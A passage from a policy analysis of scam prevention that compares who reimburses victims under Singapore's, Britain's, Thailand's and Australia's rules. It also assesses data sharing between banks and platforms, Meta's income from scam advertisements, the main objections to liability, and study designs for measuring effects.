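The exchange's record on the 2026 football World Cup is also less conclusive than it sounds. Salivio reported that all 12 fake FIFA domains in an FBI warning were already in the exchange's data. But SecurityBrief US reports that the exchange holds 1.2 billion signals, so a domain can be in its data without anyone acting on it. The better evidence is that Visa noticed unusual payments and domains and alerted Meta, which removed a network of fake Facebook pages before they reached many users.

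None of these results measures money saved. A syndicate can replace a blocked account within minutes, though it may need weeks to rebuild a well-established one. GovTech's work with a Singapore-based registrar, a company that sells web domains, doesn't show how much money was saved either. The registrar's share of scam domains fell from around 25% to 5% after it tightened identity checks. That probably hindered scammers, but some may have bought their domains elsewhere.

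The exchange also lacks many of the companies that handle the money, and in May 2026 it was still in talks with major banks. A trial by Singapore's police showed how useful banks' information can be. The police gave selected banks the details of accounts linked to scams, and for every account the police shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. In a joint operation, police and banks identified over 2,700 potential victims and averted more than S$46 million in potential losses, according to CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026). That is about S$17,000 per person, though nobody can know how much each would have sent.

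Voluntary data sharing has limits even when companies support it. Nick Maxwell of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, studied 37 data-sharing platforms and found that most still focused on domestic markets, although 91% of anti-fraud leaders considered cross-border sharing essential. Singapore went beyond voluntary sharing at home in September 2026, when its parliament gave police the power to order banks and telecoms operators to share information, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). A government can therefore make sharing compulsory without making anyone repay victims.

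GASA's new Thailand chapter is further from the daily work of blocking scams. Its members come from technology, telecoms, payments and government, and its first chair is Rajat Maheshwari, Post Today reported. They plan to exchange research, scam patterns and lessons from other countries, and use them to recommend policies for Thailand. That could improve Thai rules, but it won't identify specific accounts for banks to freeze. Thailand would benefit more if the chapter also persuaded its members to share the account numbers and web addresses that scammers use.

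### Who pays under four sets of rules

One argument for liability is that voluntary promises are weak. Google, Meta and nine other companies signed an accord in March 2026 to share intelligence and coordinate their defences (Courington, 2026, *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*). Such a promise gives victims no right to a refund. A company that has to cover scam losses saves money by preventing scams, and it can choose whether to do so with better software, more staff or slower payments. It also has a reason to use the intelligence it receives.

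Governments have divided the losses in very different ways.

| Rule | Who may have to pay | When | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, December 2024 | The bank or wallet company, otherwise the mobile operator | It broke a listed duty and the loss came from a covered phishing scam | The full loss |
| Britain's reimbursement rule, October 2024 | The victim's bank and the bank that received the money, half each | A scammer tricked the customer into making a covered payment, even if neither bank did anything wrong | £85,000 per claim |
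| Thailand's emergency decree on technology crime, April 2025 | Banks, telecoms operators and social media platforms, among others | They can't show that they met their regulators' standards | No fixed sum in the decree |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025 | Banks, telecoms operators and digital platforms, once the government designates their sector | They broke a duty, for example to prevent or disrupt scams | The loss caused by the breach, with separate fines that can exceed A$50 million |

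Singapore's rule covers only scams in which a criminal poses as a legitimate organisation, the victim enters account details on a fake website or app, and the criminal uses them to take money. It excludes payments that victims authorise themselves, according to Goh and Tok in *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*.

Banks' duties include sending instant alerts about outgoing payments and blocking high-risk activity for 12 hours after someone logs in on a new device. Mobile operators must filter out text messages with malicious links. If a bank broke a duty, it pays the whole loss. If only the operator broke a duty, the operator pays. Otherwise the customer bears the loss. *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, an infographic by the telecoms regulator IMDA, calls this a "waterfall". Companies have 21 business days to investigate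 a simple case and 45 for a complex one.

The bank judges its own conduct first, so a customer who disagrees has to go to a dispute centre or a court. Thailand's decree is better for victims in this respect, because it puts the burden of proof on the company. But a bank, an operator and a platform may each argue that another was at fault, and a victim of a small scam can't afford a long case against all three. Australia leaves similar questions to complaints procedures, and then to an ombudsman if the company and its customer can't agree.

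### A US$5,000 transfer under two of the rules

Suppose a teacher sees a fake investment advertisement on Facebook, moves to a messaging app, and then uses her own banking app to send the equivalent of US$5,000 to the scammer's account at another bank in the same country.

In Britain she would have lost about £3,750. Her bank would normally have to repay her within five business days, although it could take up to 35 to investigate. It could deduct up to £100. If it deducted the full £100, she would get £3,650, and her bank and the receiving bank would each pay £1,825. Facebook would pay nothing. The receiving bank's share matters because that bank opened the account the scammer used.

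In Singapore she would have lost about S$6,500, and she would get nothing under the framework because she authorised the payment. Her bank might offer something as a goodwill gesture.

Her position in Singapore would be different if the advertisement had led her to a copy of her bank's website, she had typed in her password, and the scammer had then made the transfer. If the bank had failed to send her an alert, it would owe her the full S$6,500. If it had done everything required, she would probably get nothing, since the mobile operators' duties cover text messages and this scam began with an advertisement.

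Whether a bank bears a loss can depend heavily on the customer's behaviour, as a case in Singapore shows. CNA's *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad* (June 2026) reported that a tribunal had found the man grossly negligent because he ignored several warnings from his bank, and the bank owed him nothing.

### What happened after the rules began

Victims in Britain get more of their money back now that banks have a legal duty to reimburse them. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that banks returned 88% of the money covered by the rule in its first nine months. In 2023, when most large banks followed a voluntary code, victims already got back about two thirds of what they lost in scams of this kind.

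It is much less clear that Britain's rule reduced scams. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses from payments that victims authorised themselves rose by 12% in the first half of 2025, to £257.5 million, while the number of cases fell by 8%. Its figures include payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, and losses might have risen faster without the rule.

Australia offers some evidence that losses can fall without making companies pay for them. Its National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings together government agencies and companies, reported that losses fell by 26% in 2024 to A$2.03 billion. Parliament hadn't yet passed the Scams Prevention Framework, so a duty to pay can't have caused the fall directly, although companies may have been preparing for a law they knew was coming.

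Singapore's police records contain a promising sign for narrow liability. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, phishing cases fell by 18%, while the average phishing loss fell by 61%, from about S$7,950 to S$3,108. During that time, the framework's fraud surveillance duty took effect, requiring banks to watch for phishing payments that take more than half the money out of an account holding at least S$50,000 within 24 hours. From October 2025, the major banks also delayed or rejected large transfers of this kind. The pattern fits a block on large transfers, which should reduce the average loss more than the number of cases.

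Cases in which victims didn't make the transfer themselves also fell faster than the rest. The police's percentages imply that they fell by about 22%, compared with 12% for cases in which victims did. The framework is a plausible cause, but Singapore introduced several other measures around the same time.

Singapore's framework may be a good rule for phishing, but even if it works perfectly, it covers very little of the money lost to scams. Phishing accounted for only 2.3% of the country's scam losses in the first half of 2026. In 80.8% of all cases, victims made the transfer themselves.

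### Whether platforms should pay

Britain and Singapore both leave platforms out of their repayment rules, although many scams begin on platforms. Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, all owned by Meta, accounted for 34.1% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2026. GASA's Thai figures of 54% for Facebook and 48% for LINE don't separate paid advertisements from private messages, a distinction that matters a great deal for liability.

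Meta's income from scam advertisements is the strongest reason to include platforms among those that bear the losses. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or US$16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. He also said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months.

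Meta didn't publish a corrected figure for its income, so outsiders can't tell how wrong the estimate was. But even a much smaller sum would give it a reason to tolerate suspicious advertisers. According to Reuters, another document put Meta's income from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk at US$3.5 billion every six months, and stated that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

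Fines can be tiny compared with what a platform earns. Singapore ordered Meta to act against impersonation scams on Facebook, with penalties of up to S$1 million for failing to comply, Marketing-Interactive reported. At US$3.5 billion every six months, Meta would earn S$1 million worldwide in about an hour. In August 2026 the police and the home affairs ministry were proposing to raise the maximum to S$10 million, or about ten hours' income.

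The order may still have worked. In Singapore, cases in which scammers made contact through Facebook's social network fell by 35.9% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, compared with 16.2% for TikTok and 10.3% for Instagram. However, Meta also removed thousands of fraudulent accounts and pages during that period because of signals from GovTech, so sharing those signals may explain part of the fall.

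Scammers may also have moved elsewhere. Cases on the online marketplace Carousell rose by 17.1%. Across all the online services subject to Singapore's special anti-scam rules, cases fell by 14.1%, almost the same as the 14.4% fall in scams overall. The police cite this decline as a sign that safeguards on platforms matter, but it would be stronger evidence if cases on these services had fallen faster than cases elsewhere.

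The public seems willing to make platforms pay. In GASA's 2024 Asian survey, nearly half of respondents thought online platforms should be accountable for their losses, and in most markets people expected platforms to refund them. Singaporeans put the most blame on banks and payment providers. These answers are a reasonable measure of opinion and don't depend on the survey's doubtful estimate of losses, but respondents may not know whether the companies they blame could have prevented the scams.

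Paid advertisements are a much better basis for liability than private messages. A platform accepts money for an advertisement and can check who is paying and review the content before anyone sees it. It often can't read an encrypted chat, and most people wouldn't want it to. A sensible rule would make the platform pay a share of the loss if a scam began with an advertisement whose buyer it hadn't properly identified. The victim would need some record of the advertisement, so platforms would have to keep copies.

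### Objections to making companies pay

Some critics fear that customers will be careless if they expect a refund. This is more plausible when someone buys a cheap phone from an unknown shop than in romance-baiting, where the victim believes the investment is real and isn't thinking about refunds. Under Britain's rule, banks can refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. Cases in Britain fell after the rule began, which is some evidence against a large increase in carelessness.

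False claims are a more serious danger. Two friends could arrange a payment of £50,000, hide the money and report a scam. This would be quite risky because the bank would have the name on the receiving account, but they could use an account rented from a stranger. Banks need time to investigate such cases. The British figures again show no sign of many false claims, although skilful ones would look like real scams.

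Wrongly blocked payments are probably the hardest problem. MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, acknowledges in its *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate. This is almost inevitable because scams are rare. If a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are scams, a system that catches 80 of the scams and wrongly stops only one legitimate payment in 1,000 will still stop about 1,000 legitimate payments. More than nine in ten of the payments it stops will be legitimate. A bank that has to reimburse every scam loss will be tempted to stop even more payments.

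Most customers may accept a short delay. For *Scam, fraud claims against digital banks in S'pore on the rise* (Chor, 2025), The Straits Times asked nine readers about Singapore's delays on large transfers, and the only one bothered by them was a business owner who had to send S$300,000 twice. Nine people are too few to represent bank customers, and a delay does much more harm to someone who needs to pay a deposit on a flat by five o'clock. Suspending accounts is worse still, and members of Singapore's parliament raised the risk to innocent people when they debated the new police powers.

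Delays are also easy to avoid. Another reader told Chor he would split large transfers over several days, and a scammer can tell a victim to do the same. A victim with S$50,000 in an account could send S$24,000 on the first day without triggering the rule, because that is less than half the balance. The rule would no longer cover the remaining S$26,000, which is below the S$50,000 minimum. Banks could fix this by looking at withdrawals over a week, but that would delay more legitimate transfers.

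Cost is a weaker objection, at least in Singapore. If banks there had had to repay all recorded losses up to Britain's limit of roughly S$145,000 per case, they would have paid about S$250 million for the first half of 2026, or about S$100 per adult a year. This estimate assumes the same typical loss in each size band as the earlier calculation from police records. A rule like Britain's would cost less, because it excludes cryptocurrency, cash and most companies' losses. Singapore's three largest banks earned about S$25 billion in 2024. A small wallet company would find refunds much harder to afford, so it might need insurance or a lower limit.

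Refunds mostly take a loss that victims already bear and spread it among banks' shareholders and customers. The additional costs to society are investigations, false claims and delays to legitimate payments. Spreading the loss seems fair when one person would otherwise lose their savings, provided that banks also have a strong reason to prevent further scams.

### A comparison that could settle the matter

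Singapore and Hong Kong would be a good pair to compare because both are rich Asian cities with many online payments and good police records. If Singapore extended its framework to transfers that victims make themselves and Hong Kong didn't, researchers could compare losses in the two cities for two years before and after the change.

Studies comparing Singapore with Hong Kong should measure how much money reaches scammers, before any refunds to victims. If that amount fell in Singapore relative to Hong Kong, the liability rule would have prevented scams. If it stayed the same and only victims' final losses fell, the rule would have moved the cost from victims to banks, which may still be worth doing to compensate victims.

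Researchers would need to check whether losses in cash and cryptocurrency rose as bank transfers to scammers fell. Singapore's police already report victims handing cash, gold and watches to scammers' helpers. If bank transfers to scammers fell by S$100 million and losses in cash and cryptocurrency rose by S$80 million, the rule would have prevented only S$20 million in losses. Researchers would also need to know how many honest payments banks delayed or refused, which police records don't include.

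The effect of information sharing is hard to test by comparing countries, because many use the same platforms and signals. Researchers could instead compare banks, which are unlikely to join the Global Signal Exchange all at once. When a bank joined, they could compare the change in its customers' scam losses with the change at banks in the same country that hadn't joined yet. They should do this both in countries where banks must repay victims and in countries where they needn't. If sharing reduced losses much more where banks had to repay victims, governments would have good reason to require both sharing and repayment.
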